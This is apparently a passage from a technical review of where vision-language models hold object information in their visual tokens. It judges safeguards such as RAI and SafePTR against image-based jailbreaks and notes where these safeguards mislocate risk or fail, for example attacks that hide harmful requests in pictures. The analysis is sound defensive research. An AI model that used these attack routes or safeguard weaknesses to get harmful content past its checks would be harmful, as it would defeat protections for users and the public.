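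The surviving answers could come from information that the encoder had already spread to other tokens. They could also come from the shape of the replaced region, because the replaced tokens are all identical and follow the object's outline as closely as the grid allows. A giraffe-shaped region might be enough to suggest a giraffe. Some answers may be guesses based on the surroundings.

The painted-out copies should have excluded guesses, but they may not have excluded all of them. The set included only objects that LLaVA-7B had found in the original pictures, yet the model named only 58.1% of them in the test, so the team probably used a different question or criterion to select them. When asked to list the objects in painted-out pictures, the three models also guessed the missing object 27 to 45% of the time.

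Enlarging the hole gives some evidence that nearby tokens hold information about the object. When the team also replaced a ring one token wide around the object, LLaVA-7B's recognition fell from 19.4% to 11.3%. A second ring lowered it only to 10.6%, although it raised the replaced share of the picture from 14% to 21%. Whatever helped the model was mostly right beside the object. But a wider hole also has a blurrier outline, so this result alone can't separate the effect of nearby tokens from that of the outline.

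The first ablations of this kind, which Neo and colleagues ran in 2024, help to separate them. The objects were small, covering 2 to 4% of the picture. To check for guesses, Neo and colleagues covered the object with noise instead of painting in a plausible background. They kept only pictures where the model then failed to identify the object, even though the noise still showed where something had been and perhaps its shape.

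The team then restored the original picture and replaced the object's tokens after the encoder. The table gives the share of initially correct descriptions that no longer mentioned the object. LLaVA-Phi is a smaller relative of LLaVA-1.5.

| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-Phi |
|---|---|---|
| The object's (about 13) | 33% | 47% |
| The object's and one ring around it (about 33) | 72% | 83% |
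| 20 with the highest integrated gradients | 33% | 41% |
| 40 with the highest integrated gradients | 49% | 61% |
| 40 at random | 2% | 9% |

Noise in the pixels stopped the model from naming any of these objects, but replacing their tokens stopped it in only a third to a half of cases. The main difference is that the encoder never received the objects under the noise, whereas it had already processed them before the replacement and could have passed information to nearby tokens. One ring of those tokens accounted for much of the remaining recognition. Leaked information therefore explains recognition better than the outline does.

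The LLaVA-1.5 column calls for some caution because all its percentages for this task are multiples of one 39th or one 41st, which suggests that they come from about 40 pictures rather than the 4,318 in the dataset. The LLaVA-Phi results don't have this pattern, and they support the same conclusion.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues found another sign that the outline matters little for recognition. When they shuffled all of the visual tokens, which destroys every shape in the picture, LLaVA-7B's recognition rose from 58.1% to 62.4%, and InternVL-3.5's fell by only 2 points. A direct test would replace the object's tokens and then shuffle all of the tokens. If the model lost the correct answers it still gives after replacement alone, those answers must have depended on the outline of the replaced region.

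The hole left by replacing an object's tokens probably matters more when the question is about position. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL on 614 photographs of paired objects. Replacing one object's tokens ruined the box the model drew around it but barely affected answers about its position relative to the other object. Replacing a ring of tokens around the object as well lowered the accuracy of those answers to 89.7%, from 96.1% with nothing replaced. In a separate test, they left the object's tokens intact but blocked every later token from attending to them. Doing this in all layers damaged the answers about position far more than blocking the same number of random tokens did.

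The contrast suggests that a block of identical tokens reveals where the object was, which is enough to answer a question about position. The comparison is loose, because the attention test may have blocked both objects at once, while the replacement test removed one at a time. Still, removal that works for one question may not work for another. For example, a model might be unable to name a masked weapon but still be able to locate it.

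### One token at a time

If an object's tokens repeat each other, removing just one should change very little. In *Beyond Intermediate States*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this on LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, by replacing single visual tokens with a padding token. They measured the change in the model's next-word probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and can't exceed 1. For most patches it was between 0.000001 and 0.00001, so small that the team worried about rounding errors.

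They therefore took two measurements. In the first, they gave the model only a three-by-three block of tokens and replaced the middle one. In the second, they gave it the whole picture and replaced the entire block. The final score is a weighted sum of the two changes, with the second counting 16 times as much as the first. This procedure gives usable numbers, but they no longer measure the effect of removing a single token from a complete picture.

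In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues gave the model only one visual token from the picture and prompted it for a description. For a patch that showed part of a carrot, the model output "Carrot" with a probability of about 80%. A single token can therefore hold enough information to identify an object. But removing that token can leave the model's output unchanged, because neighboring tokens hold the same information. A localizer that scores content and one that scores the effect of removal could therefore give the same token different scores.

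The experiment also casts doubt on attention as a guide to content. The carrot tokens received only about 0.001 to 0.01% of the attention from the text. Six patches in a blank white area received around 1% each, but when the model was given only one of them, it produced irrelevant words such as "Cat" and "Tree" with a probability below 10%. Across 6,400 patches from 100 pictures, the model's confidence in its description of a single token didn't fall as attention to that token fell.

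### Attention sinks and empty tokens

The blank patches are probably attention sinks, which are tokens that draw much attention whatever their content. In text, language models usually have them at the first position or at punctuation marks. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found the same behavior among visual tokens. In its examples, LLaVA-7B attended to the same few irrelevant patches whether it was processing the word "knife" or "cup".

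The sinks have a recognizable internal signature. LLaVA-7B's hidden states are lists of 4,096 numbers, and in a sink token, one or both of two particular numbers (1415 and 2533 in the list) become extremely large. The same two numbers are large in the token that marks the beginning of a text. Kang and colleagues turned this into a test:

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \,\in\, \{1415,\,2533\}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x_k^2}}$$

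Here $x$ is a token's hidden state and $D$ is 4,096. The denominator is a kind of average size, so $\phi$ is how many times larger than typical the chosen number is. A token counts as a sink if $\phi$ is at least 20. At that threshold, a single number contributes $20^2/4096$, or about 10%, of the vector's squared length, compared with about 0.02% for a typical one. Sink positions differ between language models, so the test needs adjusting for each one.

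When the team stopped the text tokens from attending to the visual sinks, performance barely changed. Blocking attention to the same number of random visual tokens lowered it significantly. This drop is surprising because Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced 8% of LLaVA-7B's tokens at random, and recognition fell by only 1.5 points. The tasks differed, and blocking attention is not the same as replacing a token, but the difference between sinks and random tokens may still not be the same size in other tests.

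Most visual sinks are in the background, so a localizer that used raw attention could easily flag an empty part of the wall in the workbench photograph.

Sinks are easy to confuse with register tokens, which have unusually long vectors when they leave the image encoder. Earlier work suggested that encoders use register tokens to store information about the whole picture. If so, they would be a serious problem for localization, because a token over a patch of sky could hold information about the pistol. Neo and colleagues tested this by replacing every token whose length was more than two standard deviations above the average, about three per picture. LLaVA-1.5 stopped mentioning the object in only 5% of the descriptions it had gotten right, and LLaVA-Phi in 8%. Schaumlöffel and colleagues used the same rule, and recognition rose by 1.4 points in LLaVA-7B and changed by less than half a point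 in the other two models.

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* why register tokens matter so little. For each of 1,000 unrelated pictures, they averaged the longest vectors from LLaVA-7B's encoder. The averages had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with one another, so they can carry little information about any particular picture. Register tokens also don't become the language model's attention sinks. Those form separately, although the tokens that become sinks are already very similar across pictures when they enter the language model.

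The same team identified a much larger group, about 30% of the total, that they call dead tokens. Dead tokens are also nearly the same from picture to picture, but unlike sinks they receive little attention. Their vectors point away from those of ordinary words and hardly change from layer to layer. Together, sinks and dead tokens make up about 40% of LLaVA-7B's visual tokens.

| Tokens removed from LLaVA-7B | Average benchmark score |
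|---|---|
| None | 52.7 |
| All sinks | 52.8 |
| All dead tokens | 53.7 |
| As many other tokens as there are dead ones | 50.1 |

Most of the gain from removing dead tokens came from tasks such as finding a described object, where the score rose from 54.0 to 57.7. Removing the same number of other tokens lowered it to 48.5, so repetition in the picture alone doesn't explain the gain. If a dead token lies over the barrel of the pistol, its patch shows the pistol but the token probably doesn't hold information about it, and any risk score computed from that token would be close to meaningless.

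The remaining 60% can hold a lot of information. Fan and colleagues made test pictures with an object small enough to fit into a single patch. LLaVA-7B identified six of these objects, and for five of them it also correctly answered questions about color and number. But when they placed letters on a background of a different color, the model's wrong answers about the letters' color tended to match the background. So even a token with useful content may encode its patch's surroundings instead of the patch itself.

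### Reading a token as a word

Another way to find out what a token holds is to translate it into words. The logit lens applies the language model's final step, which normally turns the last hidden state into probabilities for the next word, to any hidden state $h$. If $U_w$ is the vector that the model stores for word $w$ in this final step, the probability of the word is

$$p(w \mid h) = \frac{e^{U_w \cdot h}}{\sum_{v} e^{U_v \cdot h}}$$

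where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Neo and colleagues applied this to 170 pictures with large objects. In the best layer for each picture, on average 23.7% of the object's tokens had the object's name as their most likely word. The best layers were typically late, around the 26th of 33. In the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL, the figure was only 6.5%.

Fan and colleagues instead compared visual tokens with the model's input vectors for words, and counted a match if the object's name was among the five nearest words. About 2% of an object's tokens matched when they entered the language model, and about 10% matched after the seventh layer.

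These percentages are low, but a token that doesn't decode to the object's name may still describe its patch. In one of Neo and colleagues' pictures, some of the tokens over a sweater decoded to "diam" and "cross", probably because the sweater had a pattern of diamonds and crosses. Those words describe the patch better than "sweater" does. A token can also decode to something its patch doesn't show. In a picture of several apples, words for numbers appeared at tokens in the background. Replacing those tokens didn't change the model's description, and the number words still appeared at the same positions, so the language model had apparently produced them from the rest of the picture.

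### Does the content move into the text?

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, argue that visual tokens lose their connection to their patches as they pass through the language model, because their content spreads into the text tokens. They observed that logit lens maps for Qwen2.5-VL often highlight the wrong places. They also cite earlier findings that a model can lose half of its visual tokens without performing worse, and can describe an empty picture.

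Their remedy is an additional training objective, the logit lens loss. Suppose a training picture has a box around a cat. Let $P$ be all the visual tokens, $P'$ the tokens in the box, and $h_s$ the hidden state of token $s$ in the last layer. For the word $w$ = "cat", the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{s \in P'} \log p(w \mid h_s) \;-\; \frac{1}{|P \setminus P'|}\sum_{s \in P \setminus P'} \log\bigl(1 - p(w \mid h_s)\bigr)$$

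The first term is large when tokens in the box give "cat" a low probability. A token that gives it 1% contributes 4.6 before averaging, and one that gives it 50% contributes 0.7. The second term penalizes tokens outside the box that decode to "cat". Training adds half of this loss to the usual loss, which only rewards predicting text.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki turned the maps into outlines of the described objects and measured their overlap with the correct outlines. For Qwen2.5-VL, the overlap was 63.2% for the original model, 65.1% after ordinary training on the same data and 71.2% with the new loss. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions about which objects are present rose from 86.8% to 90.5% with ordinary training and 93.9% with the new loss, while general question answering hardly changed. The maps became more plausible, but the training directly rewards a match with boxes drawn by people,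 so the result doesn't show that the maps are more faithful.

The ablations showed that an object's information is concentrated in and around its own tokens, which seems to contradict the claim about spreading. Much of this conflict comes from testing at different layers. Neo, Schaumlöffel and their colleagues replaced tokens before the language model's first layer, whereas Esmaeilkhani and Latecki read them after the last. The findings can both be right if the model copies the relevant information into the text tokens between those layers.

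There is good evidence for such copying. Neo and colleagues stopped the last position of the prompt, where the model begins its answer, from attending to the object's tokens in any layer. The model still reached 82% of its original performance on 100 questions, and 67% when they also blocked a ring of tokens around the object, so the information must have reached the last position through other tokens. Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked all the text after the picture from attending to the object's tokens, a few layers at a time. In the LLaVA models, this hurt performance badly in the early and middle layers but hardly at all in the late ones, apparently because the model had already extracted the necessary information. In InternVL-3.5, performance fell most when they blocked the middle and later layers.

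This may also explain why Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) found, in *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, that the words of the answer attend little to the relevant visual tokens in the final layers. They see this as a cause of mistakes, but in LLaVA at least, it may mostly mean that the model has finished taking information from the image.

However, copying information from a visual token doesn't remove it from that token, and the stronger claim that mixing with text degrades visual tokens is harder to support. In the models that Esmaeilkhani and Latecki describe, the image comes before the question, so the question's tokens can read the visual tokens but can't change them. The finding that models can do without half of their visual tokens doesn't prove that information spreads between tokens either, since repetition among the tokens explains it equally well.

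The apparent loss is also partly due to the logit lens. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) gives examples in which late-layer visual tokens decoded to commas and words such as "a" and "in". The tokens still held the visual content, but a stronger component that they shared with text masked it. After the researchers removed that component, the same tokens decoded to "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck".

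Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models*, make a similar point about their earlier tool. A very long vector can dominate a logit lens map even if it points in the wrong direction. They replaced the word probability with the cosine similarity between the token and the word's vector $U_w$, which ignores length. Without training, this raised the overlap for Qwen2.5-VL from 63.2% to 66.2% on the described objects, and from 28.8% to 36.9% on a broader set of categories. Some content that had seemed lost was therefore already readable from the tokens.

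It is still unclear how much patch information the visual tokens lose by the last layer, but this makes no difference to the answer, because the model predicts each word from the last-layer state of a text token and no later layer reads the visual tokens. A localizer that uses the visual tokens' last-layer states therefore uses something the model doesn't. It can still find useful tokens. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki replaced the visual tokens that had the highest cosine similarity to an object's description, as many as the object covered, and Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy at finding the object fell from 91.8% to 77.4%. Replacing the same number of random tokens lowered it to 87.6%. They didn't report the accuracy after replacing the object's own tokens, so it is not known how close their method came to that benchmark.

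## Finding risky tokens by their closeness to unsafe concepts

If the tokens over a pistol hold information about the pistol, a localizer might find them by comparing every visual token with a vector that stands for weapons. The comparison requires no training, only simple arithmetic on numbers the model has already computed. Two recent safeguards work this way. Risk Awareness Injection (RAI) flags the visual tokens closest to a list of unsafe words and pushes them further toward those words. SafePTR flags the tokens farthest from an instruction to answer safely and removes them for a few layers. Both sharply lowered the ASR in their developers' tests, but it is much less certain that the tokens they flag are the risky ones.

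### Nine words and a threshold

Language models often refuse a dangerous request written as text but comply when part of it appears in an image. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Awareness Injection* (RAI) that the language model can still recognize dangerous content, but that visual features mask the signal. Their method, also called RAI, amplifies that signal.

The method starts from nine words: "violence", "illegal", "sexual", "hateful", "cybercrime", "misinfo", "fraud", "self-harm" and "weapons". A language model has a table of input vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. RAI looks up the vector $u_k$ for each risk word $k$ and calculates its cosine similarity to each visual token $h_v$:

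$$s_{v,k} = \cos(h_v, u_k)$$

Wherever the similarity exceeds a threshold $\tau$, RAI adds a vector that points in the direction of the word and has a length of $s_{v,k}$:

$$h'_v = h_v + \sum_{k:\; s_{v,k} > \tau} s_{v,k}\,\frac{u_k}{\lVert u_k\rVert}$$

This happens once, before the first layer of the language model, and the text tokens stay as they are.

Suppose, for example, that vectors have only three numbers. The token over the pistol is (1, 2, 2), the vector for "weapons" is (2, 0, 0) and the vector for "fraud" is (0, 3, −4). The token's similarity to "weapons" is 2 / (3 × 2) = 0.33, and its similarity to "fraud" is (6 − 8) / (3 × 5) = −0.13. With a threshold of 0.2, only "weapons" passes. RAI adds 0.33 × (1, 0, 0), so the token becomes (1.33, 2, 2) and its similarity to "weapons" rises to 0.43.

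Actual similarities can be small. In an example from Wang and colleagues, RAI flags a token for fraud with a score of 0.08. RAI then adds a vector of length 0.08, regardless of the length of the token's own vector. If the token's vector has a length of 1, its similarity to "fraud" doubles to 0.16, but if it has a length of 10, the similarity rises only to 0.088. The paper doesn't give the typical length of a visual token or the value of $\tau$, so it is hard to tell how strong the change is or how many tokens pass the threshold. It also doesn't explain how RAI handles words that a language model may split into several pieces, such as "self-harm".

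RAI scores the visual tokens before the first layer, so its flags can't depend on the user's question. This matters less than it would for a safeguard that masks tokens, because RAI adds a signal and the model can still process the picture together with the question. Adding a signal also avoids hiding hazards that the model should warn about. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found that removing a hazard's information made models less cautious, while strengthening attention to it helped.

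Comparing tokens with words is harder at this early position, though. Fan and colleagues found that very few of an object's tokens are close to the object's name when they enter the language model, and that more are close after several layers. RAI can work with a weaker match, because it only needs the tokens over a pistol to score higher than the tokens over the bench. But its words are vaguer than an object's name, and there is no obvious reason why a token over part of a pistol should be close to "illegal".

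### A weak signal in the attacks that succeed

Wang and colleagues support their explanation with an experiment on Qwen2-VL. They ran attacks from FigStep and MM-SafetyBench and measured the similarity between the visual tokens and the risk words in every layer. The similarity was lower in successful attacks than in those the model refused. The difference was small in the early layers and became clear in deeper ones. In some middle layers, the similarity fell below zero.

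They conclude that a safeguard should strengthen the signal early, before it fades. But the similarity is lowest in the attacks that succeed, so a localizer with a fixed threshold will tend to flag fewer tokens in the attacks that are most important to catch. RAI also measures similarity before the first layer, close to where successful and failed attacks look almost the same.

The experiment included only attacks, so all the pictures came from harmful requests, whether their similarity was high or low. It therefore can't show that dangerous pictures score higher than harmless ones, or that the tokens over a weapon score higher than the tokens around it. Testing the second point would require outlines of the dangerous regions, like the polygons Hang and colleagues collected, and a count of the flagged tokens inside them, which Wang and colleagues don't report.

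Some of the difference in the later layers may come from the user's request rather than the picture. The paper's prompt template puts the request before the picture, so the visual tokens can carry information from the request after the first layer. If the experiment used this template, a request with more openly dangerous wording could raise the visual tokens' similarity to unsafe concepts and also make a refusal more likely.

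### Warnings on blank pictures

The strongest evidence against RAI's claim to localize risks is its own results on JailBreakV-28K, which pairs harmful text with one of several kinds of picture. The table shows attack success rates (ASRs) for LLaVA-1.6 (also called LLaVA-NeXT) under attacks that put the harmful request in a ready-made jailbreak template.

| Picture | Undefended | With RAI |
|---|---|---|
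| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.7% |
| Generated picture | 80.8% | 8.8% |
| Unrelated photograph | 81.2% | 7.7% |
| Blank | 82.0% | 6.6% |

RAI did best on the blank pictures, which contain no risky content. The success rate of attacks that used persuasion or logical argument instead of a template fell to 0% with all four kinds of picture.

If no similarity exceeds the threshold, the sum in RAI's formula is empty and the tokens don't change, so the model should answer as it did before. The fall from 82.0% to 6.6% therefore implies that RAI flagged tokens in the blank pictures, unless the two runs differed in some other way. Any such flag is a false positive, since a blank picture shows no violence, fraud or weapons.

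The false positives were still useful, probably because a vector for a concept such as "violence" makes the model more cautious wherever it enters the input. In the workbench photograph, RAI might add the "weapons" vector to the tokens over the pistol and so prevent the unsafe answer, even though the pistol had nothing to do with that answer. RAI can therefore be a good safeguard even if it locates risky content poorly.

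Wang and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to add the same vectors to an equal number of random tokens. They varied the share of tokens that RAI changes in Qwen2-VL from 0.5% to 50%. Changing 0.5 to 1% was enough to make the model safer. Larger shares added little safety and lowered the model's score on MME, a test of visual perception. The researchers take this as a reason to change only the tokens with the highest risk. But in a picture with 576 tokens, 0.5 to 1% is three to six tokens, and the result would be the same if changing any three to six tokens worked as well.

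The paper also doesn't directly test whether the meaning of the added words matters. Its closest test varies the number of risk words for Qwen2.5-VL. The ASR on MM-SafetyBench was 7.60% with four words, 5.20% with six, 4.38% with nine and 4.30% with twelve. More words cover more kinds of risk, but they can also add more vectors to the same token, so the improvement could come from a stronger warning rather than a more specific one. Adding the vectors of harmless words, such as "furniture", would separate the two explanations.

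The system prompt may also contribute to RAI's effect. Wang and colleagues gave all models a prompt that lists six kinds of unsafe content and requires a refusal if any part of the picture or question relates to them. RAI might work largely by triggering this rule, for example by making a blank picture seem related to violence. RAI's effect on its own is unknown without a test that leaves out the prompt.

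The scoring could also count unsafe answers as safe. An answer counts as safe if it contains any phrase from a list of refusal keywords, and a second model judges only the remaining answers. The list includes "I cannot", but also "However", "In fact" and "illegal". An answer that gives the requested steps and then mentions that they are illegal would therefore count as safe. "Illegal" is also one of the nine risk words, so the added vector might make the model more likely to use it. The examples in the paper don't have this problem. In one, the user asks how to make an explosive device from a video more powerful, and the model with RAI declines and suggests legitimate fields of research. But a few examples can't show how often the keywords misclassify an answer.

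### RAI's cost and its irregular figures

RAI increased the average response time by 13%, from 2.35 to 2.66 seconds, while three other safeguards increased it by 22 to 118%. Scores on MM-Vet, a test of visual reasoning, fell by at most 0.4 points in three models. These tests measure ordinary abilities, so they don't show whether a model starts to refuse harmless questions about pictures that look dangerous. A recipe question with a photograph of a kitchen knife would be a better test, because the knife's similarity to "weapons" could cause a refusal.

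The MM-SafetyBench results warrant more caution. Wang and colleagues compared RAI with four other safeguards on six of the benchmark's 13 scenarios. AdaShield adds a safety prompt, ECSO can convert the picture into text, CoCA adjusts the scores of the next word, and ShiftDC corrects a shift that pictures cause in the model's hidden states. The table shows some of the results for DeepSeek-VL, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on pictures of written phrases.

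| Safeguard | Illegal activity | Malware | Hate speech | Rate relative to undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.04% | 50.00% | 37.42% | 1 |
| CoCA | 36.94% | 45.00% | 33.68% | 0.90 |
| ECSO | 37.76% | 46.00% | 34.43% | 0.92 |
| AdaShield | 18.47% | 22.50% | 16.84% | 0.45 |
| ShiftDC | 12.31% | 15.00% | 11.23% | 0.30 |
| RAI | 6.28% | 7.65% | 5.73% | 0.153 |

For CoCA, ECSO, AdaShield and ShiftDC, the rate with the safeguard is a constant multiple of the undefended rate. Apart from rounding, each safeguard's multiple is the same across all five models, all six scenarios and all three kinds of picture. RAI's results follow a constant multiple only for DeepSeek-VL. The paper doesn't mention this pattern.

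Some of these rates also can't come from a single count of successful attacks. The undefended malware rates are all multiples of 1/44, which suggests the scenario has 44 questions. RAI's rate of 7.65% would then mean 3.4 successful attacks.

The MM-SafetyBench tables are therefore poor evidence that RAI beats the other safeguards, and the DeepSeek-VL results are poor evidence for RAI itself. The pattern doesn't appear in the JailBreakV-28K table, which contains the results for blank pictures, or in RAI's results for Qwen2-VL on MM-SafetyBench, which all correspond to whole numbers of questions.

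However, the paper gives two different average ASRs for Qwen2-VL with the defense. The main text reports 0.00% and calls the defense perfect, while the appendix reports 4.71%, down from 49.38% without a safeguard. The appendix's detailed results do average 4.71%. The main text's table has a row of zeros, but that row is for Qwen3-VL, whose undefended rate was only 7.47%.

Qwen2-VL remained most vulnerable to pornography attacks. With RAI, 15.6% of those using a written phrase still succeeded, as did 18.4% of those that combined the phrase with a generated picture. No other scenario had a success rate above 10%. The word list includes "sexual", so a matching word doesn't guarantee strong protection against a risk.

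### Distance from a safety instruction

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *SafePTR*, take the opposite approach and measure how far each token is from something safe. Their reference point is a fixed instruction to answer "safely and accurately" and to reply "I am sorry" if the content is harmful. The model processes this instruction together with the picture and the question. If $v$ is a token's hidden state in some layer and $r$ is the hidden state that represents the instruction in the same layer, the distance is

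$$d = 1 - \cos(v, r)$$

SafePTR (short for "Safe Prune-then-Restore") removes the 10% of visual tokens farthest from the instruction. It also removes the farthest 10% of tokens in the user's question, ranking them separately because text and visual tokens start at different distances from the instruction. In LLaVA-1.5, it removes these tokens only in layers 7 and 8. A parallel copy of the computation runs through these layers with all the tokens. SafePTR then restores the removed tokens from this copy, so the later layers process the full set.

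A token can be far from a safe instruction without being dangerous. Suppose hidden states have two numbers and the instruction is (1, 0). A token over the pistol is (1, 2), which gives a distance of 0.55, and a token over the wall is (1, −3), which gives 0.68. SafePTR would remove the wall token first, although the wall is harmless. The two tokens differ from the instruction in opposite directions, but the distance measures only how much they differ. The instruction also mentions harmful content, so a token that represents something harmful might even be closer to it than a token over a patch of sky.

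RAI and SafePTR could therefore flag completely different tokens in the same picture, because a token can be far from the safety instruction without being close to any of RAI's nine words.

SafePTR also flags the same share of tokens in every picture. In LLaVA-1.5, it removes about 58 of the 576 visual tokens whether the photograph shows a birthday cake or a bomb. A perfect localizer would flag no tokens in the cake photograph. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed share may work poorly for some inputs. They chose it because harmful content varies too much between inputs, and alignment varies too much between models, for one threshold to work for all of them.

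Like the RAI team, the SafePTR team compared successful attacks with failed ones. The successful attacks were, on average, farther from the safety instruction. The distance between the centers of the two groups was 0.11 for LLaVA-1.5 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.14 on FigStep. For MiniGPT-4, another open model, it was 0.13 on MM-SafetyBench but only 0.02 on FigStep. SafePTR still lowered MiniGPT-4's ASR on FigStep from 53.4% to 3.6%. If the method worked by removing what separates successful attacks from failed ones, we would expect a much smaller improvement where the two groups hardly differ.

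### Less than 1% of the tokens, or 10%

*SafePTR* claims that less than 1% of tokens cause unsafe behavior. It counts a token as harmful if its distance from the safety instruction exceeds a threshold. By this definition, 0.62% of LLaVA-1.5's tokens were harmful on MM-SafetyBench and 0.56% on FigStep. The highest figure was 1.66%, for DeepSeek-VL2 on MM-SafetyBench.

These percentages depend on the threshold and measure only how many tokens are far from the instruction. An experiment would have to remove only those tokens to show that they cause the unsafe answers. Chen and colleagues come close with a test that varies the share of tokens SafePTR removes from LLaVA-1.5.

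| Share removed | Visual tokens removed | ASR on FigStep | ASR on MM-SafetyBench | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 51.0% | 52.3% | 30.3 |
| 2.5% | 14 | 39.4% | 43.6% | 32.1 |
| 5% | 29 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 31.8 |
| 10% | 58 | 1.6% | 1.2% | 32.3 |
| 40% | 230 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 31.1 |
| 80% | 461 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 23.6 |

Removing 2.5% of the tokens removes about four times as many as the team counted as harmful. Since the ranking uses the same distance, the removed tokens should include nearly all the harmful ones in a typical picture. But about three quarters of the successful FigStep attacks and more than four fifths of those on MM-SafetyBench still worked after the removal. The tokens counted as harmful are therefore not enough to explain most of the unsafe answers.

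Most of the improvement came when the share of tokens removed rose from 2.5% to 5%. Repeated information could explain this, because a model that can still read part of a harmful phrase might reconstruct the rest. Alternatively, removing enough tokens of any kind may disrupt an attack. Removing 5% at random would help distinguish these explanations, but the main experiments don't include a random control.

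The table does support SafePTR in one respect. The safety instruction could have prevented many attacks on its own, as a safety prompt does. But the model presumably received the instruction whenever SafePTR was active, including at 2.5%, where most attacks still succeeded. The much lower attack success rates at 5% and above must then be due mainly to removing tokens.

Chen and colleagues attribute another prominent result, a fall from 67.3% to 4.2%, to pruning harmful tokens in two to four consecutive layers. But according to their description, they removed the hidden states of all the visual tokens or all the text tokens, depending on which modality carried the attack. On FigStep, where only the picture contains the harmful request, this hides the entire request from the model in those layers. The result identifies the layers in which the attack takes effect, but does not show which tokens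 are responsible. It also fits the finding by Schaumlöffel and colleagues that the LLaVA models extract information about an object in the early and middle layers.

The effect of restoring the tokens is harder to reconcile with the idea that they are harmful in themselves, because restoring harmful tokens might be expected to make some attacks work again. With removal alone, the ASR was 3.8% on FigStep and 3.1% on MM-SafetyBench. When the removed tokens were restored in the later layers, the rates fell to 1.6% and 1.3%, and the MM-Vet score rose from 24.5 to 32.3. The team attributes this to the later layers being less vulnerable. That is possible, but it would mean that the layer at which the model processes these tokens matters more than their content.

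The paper maps the distances for one violent picture in layer 8 of LLaVA-1.5. The most distant tokens covered armed figures, smoke and terrain, but also several background patches. The team suggests that such cues from inconspicuous regions can weaken a model's safeguards, and names attention sinks as a possible cause of the pattern.

Sinks are a plausible explanation for why SafePTR flags background tokens. The one or two extremely large numbers in a sink's hidden state can turn its direction away from that of ordinary text. The sink would then be far from the instruction for reasons unrelated to danger. If so, SafePTR uses part of its 10% on tokens that contribute little, since Kang and colleagues found that blocking attention to visual sinks barely changed LLaVA's performance. Applying their test for sinks to SafePTR's flagged tokens would show how many of them are sinks.

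### SafePTR's results

SafePTR performed very well as a safeguard, whatever the flagged tokens contain. The table shows attack success rates (ASRs) before and after adding it. The MM-SafetyBench figures cover six of the 13 scenarios, as in the RAI tests.

| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | DeepSeek-VL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 51.0% → 1.6% | 53.4% → 3.6% | 54.4% → 0.4% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 52.3% → 1.2% | 44.7% → 8.0% | 59.4% → 3.5% |
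| JailBreakV-28K | 51.7% → 0.9% | 58.3% → 6.4% | 72.7% → 2.4% |

SafePTR needs no training and increased LLaVA-1.5's response time by only 4%. Immune, the strongest rival method in most of the tests, used 71,000 training examples and increased response time by 41%. SafePTR also removes a tenth of the tokens from harmless pictures, so the models' scores on MM-Vet are a meaningful check on its side effects. Those scores rose by 0.7 to 2.0 points across the three models. SafePTR needs access to the model's hidden states, so only someone who runs the model can use it.

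SafePTR also works when the picture is blank. In LLaVA-1.5, it cut the ASR of template attacks with blank pictures from 57.4% to 5.3%. This is less surprising than RAI's result because SafePTR also removes a tenth of the question's tokens, and these attacks are in the text. For the same reason, the result is not evidence that SafePTR can find risks in a picture.

FigStep is a better test of the visual part because its text is always the same harmless request. But SafePTR also removes a tenth of that request, which could change how the model responds. Removing only visual tokens would show how much they contribute, but the main experiments don't do this.

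The figures for RAI and SafePTR are not directly comparable. On JailBreakV-28K with LLaVA-1.5, RAI lowered the average ASR from 56.6% to 3.2% and SafePTR lowered it from 51.7% to 0.9%. Chen and colleagues judged the answers with Llama-Guard-3, a model that classifies unsafe content, while Wang and colleagues used the keyword list and Qwen 3.

The RAI and SafePTR papers also contain the same twelve ASRs for AdaShield on this benchmark, except that the results for noise and generated pictures are swapped. The undefended rates differ between the papers. For template attacks with noise pictures, the undefended rate is 80.5% in the RAI paper and 57.1% in the SafePTR paper. Ranking RAI against SafePTR would require running both with the same prompts and the same judge.

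## Finding risky tokens by their influence on the answer

RAI and SafePTR score a token by what it resembles. A localizer can instead score it by how much it affects the model's answer. In the workbench photograph, such a score should be low for the pistol, which did not affect the answer, and high for the altered wall, even though it looks harmless. Developers have based these scores on attention weights, gradients or the change in output after removing tokens.

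### Attention to a bomb

Attention weights cost almost nothing to collect, because the model computes them anyway. But each attention head produces its own map for every text token, so a localizer needs a rule for combining them. Park and Choi (2025), in *Risk-adaptive Activation Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models*, take the largest weight that any text token gives to visual token $j$ in a head, and average it over the heads with the strongest attention:

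$$a_j = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{(l,h)\,\in\,\mathcal{H}}\;\max_{t\,\in\,\mathcal{T}}\; a^{(l,h)}_{j,t}$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of text tokens and $\mathcal{H}$ is the chosen set of heads, each identified by its layer $l$ and number $h$. *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, an extended version of the same work, uses three heads.

Park and Choi tested two forms of the same request on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. When the user asked in text how to make a bomb, the model attended strongly to the word "bomb" and refused. When the text referred to "the item in the image" and the picture showed a bomb, the model attended little to the image tokens covering the bomb and answered.

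If this pattern is general, an attention map is least useful when the model would otherwise answer, which is when a safeguard most needs to find the bomb, because the bomb hardly stands out on the map in those cases.

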